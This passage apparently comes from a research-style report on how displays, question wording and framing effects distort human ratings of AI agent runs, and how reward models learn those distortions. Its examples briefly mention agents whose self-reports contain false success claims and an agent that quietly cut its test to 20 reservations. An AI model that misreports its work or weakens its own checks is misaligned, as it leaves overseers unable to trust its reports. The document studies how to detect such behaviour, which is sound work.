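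With so few people, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for people's confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero. People could use a web browser and sometimes did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The ticks were easy to scan but came from the agent's own account, so a false claim could get a green tick. A checklist for raters should therefore show who or what verified each item and leave unverified items unmarked.

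### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others felt reassured because the display showed evidence for each criterion they could think of.

A plan can be sensible even when the agent carries out one of its steps badly. For the aquarium question, it makes sense to find the ticket prices, multiply them by four visits and compare the total with the cost of a pass. A flowchart of these steps would look right even if the agent guessed the child's price. Suppose a sound plan has six steps and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent and any mistake spoils the result, the answer will be right only 53% of the time.

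Knowing the process still helps with some errors. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked that the reviews it used came from parents, as the task required. A flowchart can reveal a missing step like this, but not a step the agent carried out badly. People also found the specification hard to interpret without knowing how the agent had reached its answer, and they opened the full log more often when using the specification than when using the other two designs.

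Someone collecting feedback who wants raters to judge the result should therefore put the facts that determine the result next to the plan. For the aquarium, the display would show each price, its source and a clear warning that one price was an estimate.

### Summarising in stages

Some logs are too long for a model to summarise at once. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, addressed the same problem with novels. Their model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. People could judge the model's work quickly without having read the whole book. The summaries were sensible, but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books.

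The model was a version of GPT-3, and current models write much better summaries, but the procedure is still in use. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first reduces each trajectory from about 50,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word) to about 10,000. It then combines 36 of these summaries into one of about 10,000 tokens, which leaves an average of about 280 tokens for each trajectory. That is enough to suggest how agents' behaviour changes during training, which was the study's aim, but far too little for grading individual runs.

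Each stage of summarising can lose details. If a fact has an 80% chance of being kept at each stage, it has a 51% chance of surviving three stages. Rare facts are probably at greater risk, because a single deletion takes up little space in a section full of ordinary edits. Connections between distant steps can also be lost. For example, if a summary leaves out that the booking agent cut its test to 20 reservations, a later note that the test passed will look like stronger evidence than it is.

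A rater who checks a final summary only against the intermediate summaries it was built from will not notice an event that those summaries left out. People collecting feedback can have a program list every deletion, failed test and change to a test, and add this list directly to the final summary.

### Tools that select evidence

Another approach is to show raters only part of the original record. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on for its answer, highlights the relevant details, and restores the searches and filters the agent used. Across 96 runs, the tool reduced 497 visited pages to 227 and kept 86% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence.

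They tested it with 14 people who checked eight answers each, half with the tool and half with an ordinary list of sources. People who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with the tool and 168 seconds without it. Accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. As in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, the clearest benefits were in speed and confidence.

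The tool leaves out abandoned plans on purpose, because they did not contribute to the answer. This suits someone who wants to check an apartment price, but a rater judging the booking agent's decisions would not see the hour it spent on a wrong theory. Zhang and colleagues also choose evidence based on what led to the agent's answer, so a better option on a page the agent never opened will not appear.

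*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that is meant for much longer runs. Evaluators define a fixed set of activities for each family of tasks, and language models label stretches of the log with these activities. The labels appear on a timeline, and a reviewer can trace each one back to the steps it describes. A second model can recheck labels that seem uncertain and a random sample of the others.

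In one example, an agent and its helpers produced almost 13 million tokens while writing a machine-learning paper. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained work on new hypotheses, which a reader of the finished paper might not have guessed. The labels can be wrong, partly because the tool labels the helpers by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between models does not show that a label is correct.

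*From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a similar method. Experts first agree on what counts as success and which milestones matter, and software then selects decision points and links them to the log. This makes the selection less arbitrary, but experts must spend time on it before anyone judges a run.

We do not yet know whether selected evidence leads to better verdicts on long agent runs. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes comparing reviewers who see only the changed code, the raw trajectory or selected evidence. The main measure will be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. This is a better test than speed or confidence, which can both improve while reviewers still miss errors.

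### Choosing a summary and checking it

The agent's self-report is the right thing to show raters when the collector wants to predict user satisfaction and users will see only that report. For judging the work itself, a summary written by a separate model using a fixed template is safer. This costs more because the model has to read the whole log, and three million characters is about 750,000 tokens at four characters per token. The template should separate the agent's claims from the facts in the log and leave out words such as "successfully". Both runs in a comparison should be summarised by the same model, with the same template and length limit. If one run has a self-report and the other has a separate model's summary, raters will partly be comparing the writers of the summaries instead of the runs.

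Each claim in a summary should link to the part of the log that supports it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim about a result to the action that verified the result. For example, the claim "the repair works" should link to the test, and if there was no test, the summary should include that fact. Following the links takes raters time, and unopened links may only make a summary look more trustworthy. A collector can require raters to open a few randomly chosen links before they give a verdict.

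Software can check many of the claims first. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log, guided by the kinds of error they had found. On 2,356 claims from real reports, it caught 87% of those that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged were indeed unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The detector can't identify important events that the report never mentions.

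People have to read some runs in full to find what the summaries omit. The collector should choose these runs at random, because a confident summary of a bad run gives readers no reason to suspect a problem. If one summary in twenty omits a serious fault, people who read 20 runs in full still have a 36% chance of finding none of these faults. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 reads, or about 2,000 hours at 34 hours for an average raw log.

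A good log viewer can reduce that time, and several people can each read part of a run, although they may then miss connections between distant steps. A faster method is to check random stretches from many runs against their summaries, which finds common omissions but usually misses rare ones. With any of these methods, the people who check the log should reach their own verdict before they see the summary. The original raters have already formed an impression from the summary, so the collector has to pay for separate readers.

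## Wording the question and choosing how people answer

Two raters can read the same record and disagree because one was asked which agent did better and the other was asked how much the work was worth. People may also choose differently when the same options are described in different words, which psychologists call a framing effect.

### Gains, losses and partial cures

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about deaths.

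| Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people will be saved | ⅓ chance that 600 are saved, ⅔ chance that nobody is | 72% |
| 400 people will die | ⅓ chance that nobody dies, ⅔ chance that 600 die | 22% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes. Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of saving x lives is √x and the value of x deaths is −√x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200 = 14.1, while the gamble is worth only ⅓ × √600 = 8.2. In the version about deaths, 400 certain deaths are worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble is worth −⅔ × √600 = −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

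The wording is also incomplete, since "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who die, while the description of the gamble states both possible results. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, attributed part of the effect to such mismatches. The rest seems real, as DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the work with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between fully described options, and still found framing effects. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*, which combines data from 2,518 people, reports a smaller but still sizeable effect when the gamble is almost certain to succeed or to fail.

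Someone describing an agent's work also has to choose a reference point. The booking agent recovered two features relative to the worst moment of its run, but it had broken them itself, so relative to the start it recovered nothing and put two features out of service for a while. A collector can avoid some of this by having every summary report changes from the state of the system before the run and give both halves of any figure, such as 18 tests passed and 2 failed.

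Another frame makes a partial remedy look complete. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as effective in half of all cases. A repair that stops every double booking made online, but none made by phone, could likewise look better if it is described as a complete fix for online bookings. Raters need to know which bookings the repair covers and what share of the problem remains.

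Someone collecting feedback has little general reason to worry about whether to ask "which run would you accept?" or "which run would you reject?". In 1993, Shafir reported that people tended to pick the option with more striking good and bad features both when asked which one to choose and when asked which one to reject. *Accentuation and compatibility* repeated the study's eight problems with 1,026 people. Two problems showed the original effect, two showed the opposite and four showed no effect, with an average effect close to zero (d = −0.01).

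### Dates, delays and stated zeros

Questions about later consequences can give the time as a date or as a length of wait. In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005) offered students in London a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, for example £370 on 26 September or £450 the following June. Other students saw the same waits as a number of months or weeks.

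| Experiment | Chose the larger, later sum: dates | Delays | Both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money | 59% | 27% (months), 19% (weeks) | not tested |
| A chance of real payment | 65% | 22% | not tested |
| Imaginary money, three formats | 40% | 19% | 21% |

Each figure comes from about 30 people, but the gap is large and other researchers have found it many times since. The gap also appeared when people filled in a missing amount or time instead of choosing. When the students saw a date and a delay together, they chose much as if they had seen only the delay.

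One reason may be that a date seems closer than the same wait given in days. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, had people decide quickly whether a date or a number of days was the shorter wait. In their second, better designed study, a date 100 days away seemed about as distant as a delay of 93 days. The estimate from the first study was 83 days, but the range of comparisons was too narrow for this to be reliable.

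A delay counted from the end of an agent's run, such as "five weeks after the repair", has a practical advantage over a calendar date because it means the same thing whenever the rater fills in the form. If the form asks how serious it would be for a repair to fail on 5 January, that date is five weeks away for a rater in early December and already past for one in February.

A second frame spells out what people give up with each option. In *The Hidden-Zero Effect*, Gross, Magen and Dweck compared two ways of writing a choice such as £5.50 today or £7.50 in 61 days. The longer version added the zeros, so the choice became £5.50 today and £0 in 61 days, or £0 today and £7.50 in 61 days. People took the smaller, earlier sum less often when they saw the zeros, with both imaginary and real money. The researchers suggested that the zeros might turn each option into a sequence, and people like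 sequences that improve. Or the zeros might remind people of the cost of each choice.

*The Value of Nothing* (Read, Olivola and Hardisty, 2017) distinguished between these explanations in an experiment with 710 people in Britain. Stating both zeros raised the share of patient choices from 52% to 65%. The zero attached to the earlier payment produced the whole rise, and the other zero had no effect. When both zeros fell halfway between the two payment dates, the options still formed a rising and a falling sequence, but the share of patient choices was only 51%. This counts against the idea that people were responding to the sequence. People seem to notice already what they lose by waiting, but need a reminder of what they lose by not waiting.

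Suppose one agent repairs the booking system in an hour, and another takes two hours because it also adds an automatic test that will catch similar faults later. A reviewer will notice the extra hour but can easily overlook the missing test. If the form has a "tests added" row, it should therefore keep that row for the faster agent and fill it with "none". No one has tested whether this changes verdicts on agents, but leaving out empty rows makes omissions harder to see.

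### A choice, a price or an allocation

The evidence that people like improving sequences comes mostly from studies in which they chose between sequences or rated them. In one of these, by Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), 83% of people preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The total was the same, and anyone with the falling salary could have saved the early surplus and earned interest on it. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, suspected that the response mode was partly responsible. They list nine reasons to care about the order of events:

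- A rising sequence lets people look forward to good things and get bad ones over with. Each period also compares well with the one before, and people may assume that the improvement will continue after the sequence ends.
- A falling sequence suits people who fear that later rewards may never arrive, who could invest early ones, or who simply care less about what is far off.
- A flat sequence avoids having too much of a good thing at once. It treats a person's present and future selves fairly, and it also follows from a habit of dividing things equally.

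When people choose between two drawn or listed sequences, the trend is the most obvious difference, so they think of reasons to prefer improvement. Frederick and Loewenstein expected other ways of answering to bring other reasons to mind.

Participants first built their own sequences. One hundred people waiting for possible jury duty in Pittsburgh spread 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Ninety students at MIT spread 20 headaches, massages and sushi dinners over five years. For headaches, an improving sequence has most of the pain early on.

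| Group and event | Falling | Flat | Improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh: films | 19% | 55% | 26% |
| Pittsburgh: massages | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Pittsburgh: headaches | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| MIT: headaches | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| MIT: massages | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| MIT: sushi dinners | 37% | 55% | 8% |

About half of all the sequences were flat, and the rest split evenly between falling and improving. MIT students were one clear exception, as most wanted to have their headaches early. How early people placed massages was almost uncorrelated with how early they placed headaches (.03 and .05), so a general preference for having things sooner or later can't explain the answers.

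In one study, 181 Princeton students compared two laboratories' offers of pay for taking part in a year-long medical study. One laboratory offered $2,000 at once and $1,000 a year later. The other offered $1,000 at once, and the students filled in the later payment that would make the two offers equally good. Anyone who valued payments that rise over time for their own sake could have accepted less than $2,000, but only four students did, and the average answer was $2,711.

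Three more studies compared prices with choices directly.

| Sequence or timing | When people chose | When people named or compared prices |
|---|---|---|
| Greek dinner first, fancier French dinner a month later | 51% preferred it to the reverse | 37% would pay more for it than for the reverse |
| Electric shock, then ice water, then a dull counting task | 73% preferred it to the reverse | Asked for about the same pay in either order |
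| Eating a small cup of ketchup today, not later | 81% preferred today | 14% asked for less money to do it today |

In the ketchup study, the preference about timing reversed completely between the two ways of answering. People who chose a day wanted to get it over with, while people who named a price mostly did not treat an early date as an advantage.

Frederick and Loewenstein conclude that much of the apparent preference for improvement comes from the way researchers ask about it. Prices are not necessarily a purer measure, because they make people think about interest and what it is sensible to pay for, which may have little to do with how good the dinners would be. Equal prices can also mean that people ignored the order. In a follow-up to the study with the shock and ice water, 65% of 150 students asked for the same pay for both orders, even though they saw them together.

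Extrapolation, one of the nine reasons, can also affect raters, because an agent that improves during a run may look likely to keep improving. It is reasonable for raters to consider this if the collector wants to predict future work, but not if they are meant to judge only this run. Telling raters to ignore the future may not be enough, since Frederick and Loewenstein warn that people extrapolate even when researchers tell them not to.

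The response mode should make raters consider what the collector wants to measure. Raters choosing between two progress charts will probably favour the rising one. Asking how many hours of a colleague's time the finished repair would be worth directs their attention to the result. Having raters divide 100 points of credit among the steps could show which steps mattered, but raters may split the points equally out of habit. If a tired rater gives 10 points to each step of a ten-step run, the developer learns nothing about the steps. Raters could instead name the three steps that mattered most and give reasons, which prevents an equal split.

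### Side by side or one at a time

Most feedback on trajectories comes from comparisons, but a customer usually sees only one agent's work. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that joint evaluation, where people judge options side by side, makes differences of degree look more important than they feel to someone who has only one option.

In one study, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems. Some saw four sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. The others saw only one figure and made the same prediction.

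| Copies sold | All four together | One alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw only one figure cared whether anyone had bought the book, but hardly cared how many people had. Hsee and Zhang's explanation is that most people have no precise idea how good an isolated number is. They can tell little more than whether it is on the good or bad side of a reference point, which here was zero. Seeing the figures together lets people rank them and spread out their ratings. It also shrank the difference between the ratings for selling nothing and selling 80 copies from five points to less than two.

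In a study of 243 students in China, some chose between two real experiences: writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. In line with the theory, 65% chose the larger chocolate and the unpleasant task. But students who were given one combination without knowing about the other enjoyed the large chocolate about as much as the small one (1.65 and 1.94 on a scale from −4 to 4), and those writing about a success were far happier than those writing about a failure.

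The difference between joint and separate evaluation disappears when people can judge a value by itself. Hsee and Zhang repeated the poetry study with a professor's grade instead of sales. Students gave almost identical answers in both conditions because they know how good a B is.

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 people online. The poetry study gave the same pattern, but the study comparing predictions about handling 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words did not consistently do so, which leaves the claim about mispredicted feelings in some doubt. The simpler claim, that people separate imagined outcomes more sharply when they see them together, has better support and is the one that matters for raters. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate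 Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, mostly replicated a related reversal, in which people valued the lesser option more highly when they judged each one alone.

Suppose two agents both repair the booking system properly, one in 30 minutes and the other in 45. A rater who doesn't know how long such repairs usually take might give either run 8 out of 10. If raters saw the runs side by side, nearly all of them would pick the faster one. If 95% did, the logistic formula would put the runs about 2.9 points apart, which is ln(0.95/0.05). The gap would be the same between a sound repair and one that deleted a customer's records if 95% of raters preferred the sound one. The share of raters who agree reflects how easy a difference is to see and rank, rather than how much it matters.

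Comparisons therefore suit a collector who wants to detect small differences between versions of an agent. Single ratings are closer to how a user sees one result, and they are better for finding out whether work is acceptable at all. But raters who see only one run need help with unfamiliar quantities. The result with grades suggests giving them a standard, such as the usual time and number of errors for that kind of task. A rater who has just scored one run no longer judges the next one in isolation, so a collector who wants separate ratings should give competing runs to different people.

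### Steering raters towards a formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how raters answer so that their choices would fit a preference model, whereas the usual response to a poor fit is to look for a better model. In the delivery game described earlier, they tried to move people's choices towards either partial return, the sum of rewards in a segment, or regret, how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Everyone learned the true rewards before comparing any segments.

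In one experiment, the screen showed each segment's partial return or regret next to the clip, but people weren't told to use the number. In another, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback, then compared 50 pairs without seeing any numbers. A third experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

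| What changed | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| The question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear change |
| The question, in a game with chance | 10 | Not tested | No clear change |

People trained on the delivery van game and then judged a new game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth and the rewards are different. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and people trained in it reported more trouble concentrating. Training in regret also had less room to help, because regret already fitted untrained people's choices better than partial return fitted the choices of people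 trained in partial return.

In the game with chance, tunnels moved the van to a random place. The researchers also asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" in this game, hoping to move people towards change in expected return, which takes into account where the van is at the end of a segment. The shift in that direction was not statistically significant, but the question did move choices significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended. Developers therefore can't assume that a question will have the effect its wording suggests.

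These results call for caution because the statistical tests treat every comparison as separate evidence, although nine or ten people supplied all the comparisons in most groups. One unusual rater could therefore have a large influence. The changes in people's choices also did not match the changes in driving produced by the learned reward functions. Training people in partial return brought their choices closer to the formula but led to worse driving in the original game. The researchers attribute this to the formula's known difficulty in identifying the right reward. Training people in regret led to better driving in the new game, even though it had not measurably changed their choices there.

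### Clarifying a judgement or manufacturing one

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. In the delivery game, they could check the result against rewards they had set. Real work has no known rewards to check against, and there the three methods differ in how much of the judgement still comes from the rater.

Changing the question is the easiest change to defend, because a more specific question can specify what to judge without determining the answer. "Which do you prefer?" leaves each rater to decide whether to judge the result, the decisions or something else, so a developer who pools the answers mixes judgements of different things. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket is a poor decision. They suggest deliberately collecting both kinds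 of judgement. A rater could then say that the booking agent's final guess led to a good result but was a bad decision, and the developer would learn more from those two answers than from a single answer that mixed them.

A developer can go further and train raters to apply a formula. This is reasonable when the developer has good grounds for the formula, much as a school trains examiners to apply a marking scheme. But if the trained raters' judgements closely fit the formula, that is no evidence that the formula describes what people value, because the raters learned it from the developer.

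Showing raters the numbers carries the greatest risk. The experiment could display true partial returns because the researchers had written the reward function. On a real task, the only available figure would usually be an estimate, perhaps from the reward model that the labels are meant to improve. If raters followed it, their labels would repeat the model's scores, and the developer would treat them as new evidence. Facts that a program can check, such as test results and elapsed time, don't have this problem. A reward model's score should stay hidden until the rater has answered.

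Consistent answers alone don't show that a judgement is the rater's own. Frederick and Loewenstein asked 140 students which order of the French and Greek dinners they preferred and which they would pay more for. Of these, 131 favoured the same order in both answers. But 76% would pay more to have the French dinner first when the payment question came first, compared with 56% when the preference question came first. Many students apparently formed a view on the first question and kept to it. Frederick and Loewenstein argue that a true preference should reflect how a person ranks competing goals, not just which goal a task brings to mind. People collecting feedback can get closer to this by naming the competing considerations, such as speed, the final result and the risk of later faults, and asking a sample of raters, before they see any runs, to explain which should count for more.

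Raters may also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and others in which people who believed their responses would train an AI system sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it a norm. A rater might mark down a harmless shortcut because they think agents in general shouldn't take shortcuts. Both opinions are useful, so the form can ask separately how good this run was and whether agents should work this way in future.

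## What a reward model learns from these judgements

If the display, the order or the question shifts most raters' judgements in the same direction, a reward model fits that shift as if the agent's actions had caused it. Training the agent on the model's scores then makes some of those actions more common.

### Two runs and two ways of judging them

Suppose the booking agent makes two runs of five steps each, and we know the true quality of every step on a scale from 0 to 10. Run A scores (6, 6, 6, 6, 3), which is sound work with a poor last step. Run B scores (2, 5, 4, 3, 8), which is messy work with an excellent last step. Some raters add up the step scores. Others average the scores of the best step and the last one, a strict version of the peak-end rule that few people follow exactly.

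| How raters judge | A | B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding all the steps | 27 | 22 | 0.993 |
| Averaging the best step and the last | 4.5 | 8 | 0.03 |

The probabilities come from the logistic formula and depend on the scale of the scores, because a sum grows with the number of steps and an average doesn't. Raters who averaged all five steps would put A ahead by only 5.4 to 4.4 and pick it 73% of the time. The reversal is less sensitive to assumptions, since B still scores higher, 5 to 3, even if the most intense step is the worst one instead of the best.

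Suppose every rater judges by peak and end, but the developer fits the usual additive model. To reproduce a 3% share for A, the model has to put A's total 3.5 points below B's. The true totals put A 5 points ahead, so the model has to shift the difference by 8.5 points in B's favour. It could match the labels perfectly, for example, by valuing B's last step at 16.5 instead of 8, or by taking 0.85 points off each step of A and adding 0.85 to each step of B.

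More pairs narrow the choice, because the same kinds of step turn up in different runs. The model will tend to assign more value to steps that often come last, such as closing summaries, and less to ordinary work in the middle. An additive model also gives a step the same value wherever it occurs, unless the developer includes position as an input. If the model values a closing summary at 16.5 points, the agent can earn that much after every step by writing another summary, which no rater wanted.

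The additive formula is still in use. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) applied a discounted version to 350 comparisons of a robot's routes. They acknowledge that comparisons don't determine each step's reward, so they penalise large rewards and sudden changes between neighbouring steps. In our example, this penalty would spread the 8.5 points more evenly without making the step rewards more accurate.

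Their other addition is more promising for detecting presentation effects. Raters also tick reasons for each choice, such as a safe distance from obstacles, and the model learns to predict these reasons. If most of the raters who picked run B ticked "clear final report", the developer would at least know to check whether the report had swayed them. The robot reached its goal in 77.5% of test runs with the human reward and 67.5% without it, but this comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

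Additive models can also learn too little about individual steps. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that an additive model gave nearly the same reward to every step of a robot-arm task, although the true rewards varied. The model only has to give the preferred segment the higher total. In the logistic formula, the pressure to widen the gap between totals is 1 − P. This falls from 0.5 when the totals are equal to 0.007 when the preferred segment leads by five points, which leaves little pressure for learning which steps earned the lead.

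### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Random mistakes are less dangerous. Suppose raters add up the steps correctly but press the wrong button one time in ten. A's share falls from 99.3% to 89.5%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 5 points to about 2.1, but A stays ahead. With more labels, the proportion of errors in each direction settles, so the developer can be confident of the right order.

If raters judge by peak and end, about 3 of 100 labels will favour A, and about 300 of 10,000 will. The larger set gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong gap, so the developer becomes more confident that B is better.

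Random error still harms training when labels are scarce. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested training methods on simulated raters, one of which gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Agents trained on that rater's labels often performed poorly.

*B-Pref* also includes a short-sighted rater, who gives more weight to the end of a clip:

score = Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, H is the number of steps, and γ is 0.9. The last step counts in full, and each earlier step counts 90% as much as the one after it. This rater still prefers run A, by 21.6 to 18.9, and would switch to B only if γ fell below about 0.75. But in a run of 50 steps, the first step would count for less than 1% as much as the last. The same γ therefore reduces the weight of early steps only mildly in short clips but almost completely in long runs. The formula also gives no extra weight to peaks.

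Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, consider these simulated raters a step forward but note that none is based on research into cognitive biases or on data from people. A training method that works with the short-sighted rater may still fail with real people.

Developers can also estimate how noisy the raters are, by multiplying the score difference in the logistic formula by a number β:

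P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

At β = 0 the choice is random, and at high values raters almost always pick the option with the higher score. If the model uses the true totals of 27 and 22, a low β can bring A's predicted chance of being chosen close to 50%, but no positive β can bring it below 50%, so the model can't explain why 97% of raters prefer B.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this remedy on simulated people with systematic biases, who gave feedback by demonstrating the task. Estimating β led to better results than fixing it at 1 when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mostly about the best single moment, but it often did much worse than a method that knew the exact bias. Estimating β did not help when they were too optimistic about what would happen.

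Overestimating β also did more harm than underestimating it. A developer who suspects a presentation effect but can't measure it should therefore err towards treating the labels as less reliable. This limits the damage but doesn't correct its direction.

### Letting some steps count for more

If raters don't weigh all steps equally, the preference model can allow for that. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum with a weighted one:

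score = Σ wₜ rₜ

The reward rₜ can depend on everything up to step t, and the weight wₜ can depend on the whole segment. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns both from the comparisons. The weights add up to 1. If B's last step gets all the weight, and A's weight is split equally between its last step and one of its 6s, the model reproduces the peak-end scores of 8 for B and 4.5 for A without changing the quality of any step.

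Once the model is fitted, the developer trains the agent on the rewards and discards the weights. If the weights have captured the raters' focus on endings, the agent won't learn it. But fitting the model doesn't guarantee this, and the focus on endings can still inflate the rewards, as it does in an additive model.

Kim and colleagues supplied the labels themselves, between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task, and trained simulated robots on the results.

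| Tasks | True reward | Additive model | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The scores in the first two rows are relative to an expert's, and those in the last row are percentage success rates. The largest gain was in the mazes, where the weights rose sharply at important moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

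These results don't show that people weigh steps unequally. The method also did well on labels from a program that added up the task rewards, so some of its advantage may come from its more flexible model.

The advantage did not carry over to all later tests. On eight robot-arm tasks with 100 comparisons each, Preference Transformer succeeded 34% of the time on average and a plain additive model 45%, based on figures reported by Gao and colleagues. With 200 comparisons, the averages were 39% and 42%. They suspect that Preference Transformer was too complex for some of the tasks, and they found its weights hard to interpret.

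Their own method kept the weighted sum but took the weights from an expert's demonstration, giving more weight to steps that more closely resemble something the expert did. Average success rose to 62% with 100 comparisons and 69% with 200. Because the weights don't come from the raters, the weights can't reproduce a preference for endings. But a step unlike anything the expert did gets little weight, so if the booking agent deleted a customer's records, that step might hardly count. *PrefMMT* (2024) stays closer to the original idea by learning the weights from the comparisons.

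### Rewards that depend on what came before

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, keep the sum but give the reward model a memory:

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁)

G is the score of the whole trajectory, sₜ the situation at step t, and aₜ the agent's action. The hidden state h is a running record that the model updates at every step. In one task, a treasure is worth something only if the agent has already picked up a key. The agent's position doesn't show whether it has the key, so the hidden state has to record this.

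A model with memory can also express a peak-end verdict as a sum of step rewards. It tracks the best step so far and rewards each step by how much that step changes the verdict.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verdict so far | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| A: reward for the step | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| B: verdict so far | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 8 |
| B: reward for the step | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

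The rewards add up to 4.5 for A and 8 for B, matching the raters' judgements. Three sound steps in the middle of A get no reward, while the end of B gets 4 points.

On the treasure task, the best model that gave each step its own reward predicted total scores with a mean squared error of 0.39, compared with 7.76 for a model without memory. Agents trained with the best model did nearly as well as agents given the true rewards and hidden states, and did better on two of the five tasks. On nearly every measure, Early and colleagues had to scramble at least 30% of the labels to make this model as inaccurate as the memoryless one with clean labels.

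A program produced all of those labels by giving each whole trajectory an exact score. People usually choose between two runs instead, which provides much less information. Scrambling labels at random also doesn't test the effect of a bias that most raters share.

### A biased rater or one who values endings

A model can predict every label and still leave the developer unsure why raters preferred B. At least three explanations fit:

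- Raters want the highest total, but their memory or the display makes the finish count for too much.
- Raters really do value a strong finish.
- Raters add up the steps correctly but expect B's final position to lead to better results later. If they expect 8.5 more points from B than from A after the runs end, their choices will be the same.

*SP3O* (2026) treats people's interest in where a segment ends as a flaw in the additive model rather than in the people. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with those of a program that added up rewards, the two often disagreed, partly because people noticed which way the robot was heading. A person whose choice differs from the one based on summed rewards may therefore be responding to something the sum leaves out.

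Early and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden state describes the rater's mind or a feature of the environment that only the rater can see. They leave open whether an agent should maximise rewards that include the bias. Whether caring about endings is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to measure. More comparisons of the same kind can't show whether a rater is biased or values endings, because both kinds of rater would give the same answers. The developer still has to choose between correcting for a bias by rewarding run A and respecting a preference by rewarding run B.

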